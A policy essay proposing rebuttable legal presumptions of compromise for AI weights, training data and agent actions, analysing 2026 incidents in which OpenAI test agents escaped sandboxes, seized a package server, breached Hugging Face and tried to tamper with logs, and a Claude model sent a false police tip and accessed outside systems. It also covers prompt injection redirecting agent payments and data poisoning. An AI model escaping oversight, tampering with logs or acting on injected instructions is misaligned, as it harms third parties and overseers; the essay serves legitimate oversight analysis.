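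The study did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model something more dangerous than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code on cue. Its largest model was also far smaller than today's leading models, which go through much more training afterwards that might weaken the effect. Still, 250 documents might take up only a couple of megabytes, so a developer cannot rebut a presumption of alteration by showing that an intruder had little time or wrote little data.

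A developer with no hashes from before the intrusion may be unable to rebut that presumption, and any model it has since trained on the data would also be in doubt. But hashing is quick. At one gigabyte a second, a single machine could hash a 10-terabyte dataset in under three hours. It would therefore be fairer to hold missing hashes against a developer than missing network logs, which can be lost because a disk filled up.

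## How the rule would work for agent permissions and actions

Byte counts and file hashes are of little use for agent permissions, because a thief needs only a short access token. The developer can quickly cancel a stolen token, but canceling it doesn't reveal what someone did with it beforehand.

A rule for agents needs two presumptions. The credential presumption would be that every credential the agent could reach is compromised, and the action presumption would be that what the agent did with those credentials was unauthorised.

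### New passwords and cancelled orders

The usual response to the credential presumption is to rotate the credentials. In the 48-hour case, the developer replaced its agent's token without waiting to learn whether anyone had copied it. That was sensible under the threshold formula, p > K/(K + L). If missing a stolen token is 999 times as bad as replacing a safe one, rotation is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 0.1%. An engineer can also replace a token in a morning, while proving that nobody copied it could take a week.

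The action presumption can change who owes money to whom. Suppose an agent orders $5,000 of printer parts. If the law presumes that nobody authorised the order, the buyer can ask for a refund, and an honest seller that has already shipped the parts may lose them. If cancelling a genuine order is as bad as upholding a false one, K equals L and the threshold is 50%, so a suspicion strong enough to justify changing passwords may be far too weak to justify cancelling the order.

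### Orders to assume the worst

US government agencies have worked under versions of the credential presumption since at least 2020. That December, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, in response to a backdoor in SolarWinds Orion, a program many agencies used to monitor their networks. The directive required civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, treat every computer it monitored "as compromised by threat actors" and reset every credential the software used or stored. An agency did not first have to find signs of an intruder on a particular computer.

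In January 2021, CISA replaced that part of the directive with a rule much closer to a rebuttable presumption. If an agency had "forensically demonstrated" that the backdoor had done no more than send its first signals to the attackers, it could rebuild Orion and use it again after telling CISA how it had checked. An agency that could neither analyse its systems nor search them for known traces of the attack had to "assume breach", report it and ask CISA for help finding a specialist. Missing evidence therefore counted against the agency, as it does against a hospital under HIPAA.

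Before rebuilding its Orion server, even an agency that had cleared itself had to change every credential the server had used. An investigation can show that an intruder probably went no further, but changing the credentials takes little extra work and guards against the chance that this finding is wrong.

CISA gave agencies no way to rebut the presumption of compromise in 2024, when attackers were exploiting flaws in two Ivanti products that control access to office networks. Under CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, agencies running the products "must assume domain accounts associated with the affected products have been compromised". They had two days to disconnect the products and about a month to reset passwords twice and revoke tokens. Some intruders had hidden their traces well enough to make the tool that checked for tampering less effective, so a clean result was weak evidence that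 a product was uncompromised. Dark Reading's *CISA Orders Disconnecting Ivanti VPN Appliances* also advises that it is safer to assume every connected account is compromised than to guess which ones are. The month-long deadline suggests that rotating credentials is only relatively easy, since replacing thousands of passwords across a government department takes a lot of work.

### The Drift tokens

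The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 are a closer parallel to a compromised agent. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, and its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other systems. Thieves used stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce, where many of those customers kept their sales records.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that linked their two products. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A customer could follow that advice and still have no reason to check what a thief had already taken. A notice under the credential presumption should therefore state that someone else may have the old token, and since when.

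Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators then found that on 9 August the thief had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google updated *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) to advise customers to treat "any and all authentication tokens stored in or connected to" Drift as potentially compromised. Google also revoked the email tokens, about eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. A presumption covering every credential Drift held would have closed that gap.

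"Every credential the agent could reach" must also include secrets inside the data it could read. The Drift thief searched the copied records for passwords and keys to customers' cloud accounts, and Larsen and colleagues recommended that customers run the same search and replace whatever they found. An agent that can read a mailbox can also reach any password emailed to its user. An intruder can't copy a key held in hardware but may still have used it, so the developer should revoke the agent's permission to use that key.

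The presumption should also cover the period before the first sign of compromise. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, months before the thefts from Salesforce. A review that started with the first suspicious download in August would have missed the period in which they took the tokens.

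### Who has to prove that a payment was authorised

Payment law is the best precedent for the action presumption, because banks and customers have argued for decades about withdrawals that the customer denies making. In any case about a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act (GovInfo text) requires the bank to prove either that the transfer was authorised or that the conditions for charging the consumer part of the loss are met. The consumer's share is usually at most $50, but it can be higher if the consumer is slow to report the problem.

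The EU's second Payment Services Directive is more specific about evidence. Article 72 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) requires a provider whose customer denies authorising a payment to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it. Authentication means checking the customer's credentials. But a record that someone used those credentials "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority.

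A valid token shows that an agent, or someone holding its token, made a request. It doesn't show that the user wanted the request made, because an agent following a criminal's instructions still presents a valid token.

The European Commission's 2023 draft of a replacement regulation would make the provider prove that a payment was "authorised", not merely authenticated (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 55 Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions*, 2023). According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council had adopted its position on 29 October, but the regulation was not yet law in early November because the European Parliament still had to vote.

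Article 72 also divides the burden of proof when a separate company starts the payment for the customer. That company must prove that its own part worked properly. The bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the other company if that company was at fault. This would suit agents well, because users could get their money back without first working out whether the developer, the bank or a website had failed.

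### When the user gave the agent access

US payment law has a gap that matters for agents. The *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (1978) does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card for groceries may therefore have to pay for video games the teenager buys with it.

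*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, applies this to AI. If a user gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what the user intended. That is the reverse of the action presumption. CBA, a trade group for US consumer banks, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. By contrast, Lande thinks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The statute refers to a "person" whom the consumer gave access, and the payments company Chargeflow (2026) found no guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026.

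The exclusion could also make the result depend on the thief's technique. If a thief copies the agent's token and makes a payment, the user never gave the thief access, so the payment is probably unauthorised. If the thief hides instructions in an email and the agent makes the payment itself, the bank can argue that the user gave the agent access. The user loses the same money either way, so an action presumption should cover both cases.

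The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The act's official commentary treats the agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but this provision doesn't cover mistakes made by their own agent.

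This approach makes sense because sellers can't see what a buyer told an agent, and might refuse to deal with agents at all if buyers could disown their orders. The Uniform Act leaves buyers some room to dispute an order by claiming that their agent was taken over, because an electronic record binds a person only if it was that person's act. The seller can use any evidence to prove that the order was the buyer's act, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked.

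The action presumption should therefore apply mainly between the user and the developer that supplies the agent. An honest seller would keep its contract, and the developer would compensate the user unless it could show that the user had authorised the order. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled and sees more legal risk in disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them. Limiting the presumption to the second kind would also interfere less with existing law.

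### A malicious message and 200 tool calls

Suppose a shop owner uses an agent to answer email, maintain the shop's website and pay suppliers. One morning the agent reads a message containing hidden instructions to send the shop's customer list to an outside address and pay a new account. Over the next hour the agent makes 200 tool calls (requests to other systems).

The message alone should not trigger the action presumption, because an agent that reads email will meet attempted scams all the time, and most will probably fail. An odd-looking payment alone should not be enough either. Under an April 2026 Council of the EU text of the new payments regulation, an unusual payment order does not by itself justify a suspicion of fraud. But here two payments went to the account named in the message, which shows that the outsider's instructions worked. The presumption should also apply if the agent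 read the message and the records of what it did next are missing.

Once triggered, the presumption should cover every later call that changed something or sent information out, until someone cut off the agent's access.

| Tool calls after the message | Number | Does the rule presume them unauthorised? | What could rebut this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emails | 110 | No | |
| Reading website code | 60 | No | |
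| Sending emails | 12 | Yes | The owner's approval of the exact text |
| Changing website code | 10 | Yes | A task set before the message, and a person's review of the change |
| Making payments | 8 | Yes | Limits the owner signed before the message, naming the payee and amount |

Presuming that the 170 reading calls were unauthorised would achieve little, because there is no order to cancel and no money to return. The calls still matter for the credential presumption, because any password in the emails or code they read needs replacing. A request to an outside website should count as sending information, even if it looks like reading, because an agent can put stolen data in the web address.

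Suppose the records clear 22 of the other 30 calls. The owner approved nine of the emails word for word, a human programmer reviewed seven code changes for a job the owner had set the day before, and six payments went to regular suppliers for amounts on a signed list. That leaves three emails, three code changes and two payments. The developer should reimburse the owner for those two payments, and the owner should undo the three code changes and warn the customers on the list.

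The developer should have the burden of persuasion, as banks do under payment law. Otherwise a log of valid tokens would be enough to end the presumption.

A replay might provide further evidence. The developer could restore the agent to its state just before the message arrived and run the task 100 times without the message in a simulated copy of the shop's systems. If the agent made a disputed payment in 95 of those runs, the message probably did not cause it. But a simulation may leave out something that affected the agent's choice. The developer would also be testing its own product, so an outside expert should be able to repeat the test.

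No single company should hold all the records. The email host, the website's code host and the bank should each log the requests they receive, because an intruder who controls the agent may be unable to alter those logs. The Drift thief deleted the jobs that had run the searches, but Salesforce's logs survived. If the developer in the example lost its record of 50 calls, the three services could still show which calls had sent an email, changed the code or moved money.

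Those services can't show why the agent acted. Only the developer has the text the agent read and the instructions it followed, so the developer should keep both, with a copy on a system the agent can't reach. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA required agencies that kept using Orion to store logs separately for at least 180 days. The shop owner should keep the signed limits and have a right to copies of the other records. Otherwise, like the subpostmasters, she could be unable to get the records she needs to defend herself.

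### Takeovers, overreach and regret

The example concerns an outsider's takeover, but users will also dispute actions in which no outsider was involved.

| What happened | Example | Credential presumption | Action presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider took over | Hidden text redirects a payment | Applies | Applies |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Told to buy one laptop, it buys ten | Does not apply | Applies between user and developer |
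| The user regrets the result | The agent books a permitted flight with a long stopover | Does not apply | Does not apply |

When an agent buys ten laptops instead of one, new credentials won't help, because the same agent would receive them. The user needs to suspend the agent or narrow its permissions. The seller did nothing wrong, so the dispute over the nine extra laptops should be between the user and the agent's developer.

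EU payment law has a precedent for overreach. If a payer lets a merchant collect a payment without fixing the amount, and the merchant takes more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer can claim a full refund within eight weeks. The payment still counts as authorised, so if the provider asks, the payer must prove that the amount was unexpected. For agents, the rule could require the user to show that buying ten laptops went far beyond the request and the user's past spending. The developer would then have to prove that an instruction covered the purchase.

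The presumption isn't needed for users who merely regret what their agent did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that users will seek refunds when an agent picks inconvenient flight times or the wrong handbag. Existing consumer law covers some of these complaints. US credit card rules, for example, let buyers dispute charges for goods that they haven't accepted or that didn't arrive as agreed, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. If a bare denial were enough to trigger the action presumption, a user could have an agent buy concert tickets, keep those that rose in price and deny authorizing the rest.

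### Proving what the agent was allowed to do

Without a record of what the user asked for, it is often hard to tell whether an agent overreached or the user simply regrets the purchase. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes one way to create such a record, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The protocol uses an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate", cryptographic signatures that tie a purchase to limits the consumer has set. If hidden text in a web page changed the agent's shopping list, the new purchase should no longer match what the consumer signed.

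A signed mandate can allow a fraudulent payment if its limits are too broad. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent with standing instructions to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. A fraudster who learned the details of an order could send a matching invoice with a different bank account number, and the payment would be within the mandate. A mandate that also listed each supplier's account number would stop this, but the user would have to update it whenever a supplier changed banks.

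Records must also distinguish the agent from its user. If an agent logs in to a bank with its user's password, the bank's log can't show which of them made a payment. Giving each agent its own credentials would solve this and let the user cancel one agent's access without losing their own. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them and how to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. The paper outlined a possible project and set no requirements.

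Some payment companies already have to keep part of this evidence. The EU's banking authority advises banks to keep records of how a customer authorised a payment, including the request they received if another company started it (EBA, 2023). Chargeflow reports that at a Reuters event in September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies against using agents to avoid blame and argued that audit trails show what really happened. He also thought it was too early for new laws on AI agents. But without a law, a developer can decide how much of the audit trail to keep, and the user may learn what is missing only after losing money.

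## How the rule would have worked in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published accounts that give dates for the events, which makes this incident the best available test of the rule. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI lost control over what its agents could reach, but no outside thief was involved.

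### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, environments that are supposed to limit what the agents can reach. The agents got software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on this server in May.

On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the disallowed internet access. Agents were still sending requests out through the server in early June.

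On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

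The agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they took credentials, private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.

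### What each trigger would have required

The three classes of trigger were designed for intruders who might copy weights, so in these incidents the rule would instead have to presume that the agents could still get out of the test environment and that every credential they could reach was compromised.

The credential presumption should apply here because these agents took credentials they had not been given and shared them with other agents. It would not normally apply to agents that merely exceed their instructions.

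| Date | What someone at OpenAI knew | What the rule would have started | What OpenAI would have had to show | Could it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | An inquiry with a deadline | That the route was closed | Only after closing it |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the internal network | An inquiry with a deadline | That they had gained no higher privileges | No |
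| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of the package server | A presumption, if they could have altered its logs | That they could no longer get out | Depends on the standard of proof |
| 8 to 18 July | Apparently nothing | Nothing | Nothing | |
| 19 July | An internal service was behaving oddly | An inquiry, then a presumption | That the alert was false | No |

The rule would probably have helped most in May. A two-week deadline would have given OpenAI until 9 June to find out how the agents got out and what they did outside. It would probably have found that they had used Hugging Face access tokens that others had accidentally published, and it could have warned Hugging Face a month before the breach.

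An early inquiry might also have changed the internal research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI trained that model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and that such probing had become more common in one training run. Closing the route in early June would have removed only some of that practice, because agents learned similar tricks in other tasks.

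None of this would have happened if the team that noticed the internet access had told nobody. HIPAA's test would help because it starts the deadline when any employee knows of the incident.

The June alert is a harder case for the rule. A hacking test sets off hacking alarms, and most such alerts are probably harmless, so the on-call staff had some reason to let the run continue. A two-week inquiry would also have been useless, because it would have ended on 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face.

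A developer can pause a test, much as an exporter can hold a shipment until it has resolved a red flag. If the rule had required a pause, the staff would have had to justify continuing rather than stopping. They would have had to check whether the agents had gained higher privileges. The agents had created two administrator accounts the previous evening, so OpenAI might have discovered the takeover eight days earlier.

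### Would the rebuild have passed?

On 7 July, OpenAI's best evidence would have been the rebuilt server. OpenAI had removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the flaws it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

If OpenAI had only needed to show that it had closed the known routes, a regulator would probably have let the tests resume. The agents would then have escaped about 35 hours after those failed attempts, as they did. Nobody can prove that software has no unknown flaws, so requiring that proof would have made the presumption impossible to rebut.

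A better question would have been what the agents could reach if they took over the package server again. Nobody needed to know about the new flaw to ask this, because agents had already used the server to reach the internet in May and taken control of it in June. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent got out through the package server instead. The controls therefore offered little protection once the server failed, and OpenAI could not have shown otherwise two days earlier.

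OpenAI could have met this standard by loading the packages in advance and disconnecting the server from the internet. That would have delayed some tests, and others might not have worked. After the breach, OpenAI went further. It first blocked all outbound access from its research workloads and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

A written explanation would have been a second obstacle to resuming. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, it was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July. If OpenAI had needed to write a final report with specific reasons, as US contractors must after a possible loss of classified material, somebody would probably have compared the June findings with the July ones. The leaders might then have realised that they were dealing with both a faulty server and agents working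 together to look for ways out.

Whether the rule would have prevented the breach depends mostly on the standard of proof. Requiring fixes for the known flaws would have changed very little in July, but requiring a second barrier that still worked after the server failed might have stopped the agents.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert between 8 July, when the agents escaped for the second time, and 19 July. A presumption could not have helped during those days, because nobody had noticed an event that would trigger it.

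OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested the system on an incident the company already understood, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

An alert is also not enough if the staff who receive it can let the activity continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they are paged about a severe alert and "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that it is false.

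This works as a rebuttable presumption, although it isn't called one. The page triggers a presumption that the alert is genuine, and the staff have the burden of showing that it isn't. The standard is stricter than HIPAA's, which requires showing only a low probability of compromise. But it is a company policy, so OpenAI can change or ignore it without breaking any law.

The events of 19 July give a rough idea of what the 30-minute limit could prevent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. According to the timeline, at 14:43 agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI system that stores them. This was about two hours after a 30-minute limit would have run out.

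The real gain might have been smaller. OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so the responders may not have known at 12:33 which runs to pause. OpenAI is now building a tool to stop evaluations by type.

### What Hugging Face could rule out

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, had to decide what to assume about its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens.

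Hugging Face in effect applied the credential presumption to itself, and this worked well. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about Hugging Face credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

Hugging Face's evidence about the attack was unusually detailed. Its 16 July disclosure drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, which it analysed with an AI model running on its own machines. A fuller timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But the number of recorded agent actions doesn't show how many went unrecorded. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, is careful to call the earliest entry the first "recovered" action.

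Hugging Face's two assurances about tampering also differed in strength. It said its published packages and container images (bundles of ready-to-run software) were "verified clean", which implies that it checked them. It said only that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with the public models, datasets and apps on its site. How much that means depends on how many files it examined and what it compared them with. Under a presumption of alteration, the first assurance might be enough once Hugging Face described the check, but the second would need much more detail.

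On 16 July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the breach affected customers' or partners' data. A rule like Regulation S-P would have treated everyone with sensitive data on the affected systems as exposed until the company could rule them out. That assumption would have been partly right, since OpenAI later confirmed that agents had taken rows from private datasets and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The rule would probably also have worried many customers whose data was untouched.

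### What outsiders got to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour, and three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI (opening of the review, reproduced by beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, and that their efforts to get cheating past the automatic scorer included trying to tamper with logs.

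Altered logs would raise a presumption of compromise. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate logs changed the ones its graders and monitors ultimately see. If that is right, the logs are still good evidence. A regulator should want an outsider to confirm this, because otherwise the developer would be vouching for the records it relies on.

Greenblatt also notes that OpenAI limited the period in scope to 7 to 13 July. The decisions that a presumption was most likely to change were made earlier, on 26 May and 27 June. Reviewers should be able to start from the first known anomaly. Otherwise, they will learn much more about how the agents behaved than about why nobody stopped them.

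California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a regulator would not have known about most of the triggers, so a presumption that depended on OpenAI's reports would rarely have applied.

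### A false murder tip

On 18 July, before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave none.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

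A presumption would have added little. Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did, so there was no gap in the evidence to fill. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, so it is debatable whether the model exceeded its permissions. The action presumption also mainly settles disputes between a user and a developer. Here Anthropic was both, and the police were outsiders who had no way of knowing that an AI model had written to them.

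The police needed someone at Anthropic to read the transcript sooner. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence rule might have helped, because it would have started the reporting deadline when a careful developer would have found the tip. The police complaint covers both detection and reporting, so it is hard to tell how much of the two months a reporting deadline could have saved.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

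The server case fits the rule better than the tip does, because someone had confirmed unauthorised access to a real system. The server's owner could reasonably presume that the server was compromised until it saw evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be Claude's transcript, which should list every command. The owner doesn't have it, so a rule for such cases should require the developer to send it with the notice.

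Anthropic's assurance covers only the incidents it has found, and an earlier search missed one. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found transcripts that the July search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

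The first search found three of the four incidents now known, so its coverage was at best about 75%. Four incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but a regulator who heard in July that Anthropic had found three should not have concluded there were only three.

Anthropic has since made two changes that resemble OpenAI's. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which puts the burden on the company to show that access is safe. It also built a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works before anyone has noticed a problem, which a presumption can't do.

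### The closest case involving weights

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public in 2026. In September, US agencies warned that six Chinese AI firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation does not require access to the weights, so the rule would not have applied.

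The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July may be a better test of the rule. OpenAI did not report whether any of them could unlock model weights. If one could, reading it would have counted as confirmed unauthorised access to a system that can reach the weights, and OpenAI would have had to investigate by a deadline.

The agents were searching for test answers and did not appear to be looking for weights, so the chance that they copied any was probably low. But they also created internet-facing connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to outsiders. Under the rule, OpenAI would have needed to show from its access logs that nobody used the secrets to open weight files, or from byte counts that too little data had left its systems to include the weights.

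By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research models involved, and it later began replacing the encryption keys. Those steps make future misuse harder but don't establish whether anyone had already copied the weights. OpenAI is also adding alarms for unusually large transfers from its research systems, which would make copying easier to detect in a future incident.

### Time lost before and after anyone noticed

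A presumption can shorten only the delay after someone notices a problem, and in several of these incidents most of the delay came before that.

| Event | Delay before anyone noticed | Delay before the developer acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in May | Little or none | 41 days to close the route |
| OpenAI agents take over the package server | About a day | 8 days to discover the takeover |
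| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8 days until OpenAI's first alert | 1 day to link the breach to its agents |
| OpenAI agents read stored secrets on 19 July | None, since the alert came first | Over 5 hours to begin stopping the tests |
| Claude gains unauthorised access to an outside system in January | About 7 months | At most a few weeks to notify those affected |
| Claude sends the false police tip | About 2 months, including the delay in reporting it | |

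The rule would probably have sped up OpenAI's response in May, in June and on 19 July. Each time, staff had a warning that they could have treated as serious until they had shown that it wasn't. The May delay mattered most, because closing the route then would have left more than a month to investigate before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Better detection would have mattered more than a presumption for the breach itself and for the January incident, and probably for the police tip. A legal duty to review transcripts regularly would have helped in those cases even without one. At OpenAI, a review in early June might have found the message board while agents were still using it mostly to ask each other for missing files.

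## What should follow, and how developers would respond

When OpenAI's monitoring caught agents probing its network in June 2026, pausing the test would probably have caused little more than a delay. Suspending a model for every customer is far more disruptive, so the response has to fit the strength of the suspicion. Even before any intrusion, a company that expects to suffer for every anomaly it finds has a reason to look less hard for them.

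### Seven steps, from saving logs to paying a fine

In the 48-hour case, the chance of theft was about 1.8% after a search of the surviving logs found no sign of it. Under the threshold formula, a step is worth taking if a false alarm would cost less than about 2% of the loss the step could prevent. Saving the logs easily meets that threshold. The table lists seven steps, roughly from mildest to most severe.

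| Step | Model weights | Training data | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Include the cloud host's byte counts | Include old backups and hashes | Include what the agent read |
| Rotate credentials | Stops further copying only | Stops further reading or editing | Makes stolen tokens useless |
| Report confidentially | Yes | If the data is private or someone may have altered it | If the agent may have acted on outside systems |
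| Bring in an outside investigator | If network records are missing | If no earlier hashes exist | If records of the agent's actions are missing |
| Notify affected parties | Governments and likely targets | People in the exposed records | Owners of the systems the agent reached |
| Pause use | Only if someone may have altered the weights | Stop training on the data | Suspend the agent |
| Pay a penalty | For proven failures | For proven failures | For proven failures |

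The developer should copy its logs before it rebuilds a server, because a rebuild can wipe the evidence.

A pause is easy to misapply to weights. If a thief has a copy, switching off the developer's service hurts only the customers, because the stolen copy keeps running. A pause makes sense if someone may have altered the weights, since customers could be using a model with a hidden fault. Pausing an agent stops the harm directly.

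The table limits penalties to proven failures because, as *M.D. Anderson* showed, uncertainty that justifies a notice may not support a fine.

### Planning for a copy that nobody can recall

When model weights are presumed compromised, the useful response is to plan as if an adversary has the model. Training a replacement does not disable the stolen copy, so a developer cannot fix the problem the way a bank does when it issues a new card after losing a card number.

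The developer should test what the model can do without its safeguards, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them. It should also trust the public version's defences less. A thief can test prompts on a private copy, without risking a ban, until one gets past the model's refusals, and then try that prompt on the public service. Filters that run outside the model would help, because the thief may not have copied them.

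A government could warn the people the model would be most useful for attacking. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run it on widely used programs and report any flaws to the maintainers before the thief finds them. Much of this work would be worth doing even if the presumption turned out to be wrong.

### Deadlines, judges and endings

Logs expire, so the duty to save them should begin as soon as the developer confirms the access. A first report could follow within 72 hours and a full rebuttal within 60 days. An agent's tokens need a much shorter deadline, ideally hours, because a thief can use them immediately.

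Any deadline gives a company a reason to misstate the date from which it runs. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 serious incidents that firms disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They could not observe when a firm discovered an incident, so they looked at share sales by its insiders. These rose sharply in the ten days before the official discovery date, and 24% of the incidents were accompanied by extra insider sales, averaging about $1 million. Signs of misdating were more common when the incident was severe or the firm faced a deadline.

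An insider might sell on a rumour before anyone has confirmed an intrusion, so 24% isn't a measured rate of lying. It is still high enough that a regulator should take the start date from machine alerts and staff messages rather than rely on the company's stated date.

A developer should not judge its own rebuttal, although HIPAA lets a hospital do so unless someone challenges it. The office that imposes fines is also a poor choice, because a developer that fears a fine will hand over as little as it can. A small technical agency with the right to inspect servers would be better, and a developer that loses should be able to appeal to a court.

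The presumption should end when the developer brings the chance of copying below the threshold. It should also end if someone finds a copy, because that confirms the compromise, or if an equally capable model becomes free to download, which leaves little harm to prevent. A year without signs of copying is not enough to end it. For an agent's credentials, the presumption can usually end within days, once the developer has revoked the tokens and checked what anyone did with them.

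### Why a developer with good evidence would show it

A regulator might not need a presumption if developers with good evidence volunteered it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* (1981) give a reason to expect that they would. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* calls the result "unraveling". The firm with the best news discloses it, so buyers can infer from silence that a firm does not have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

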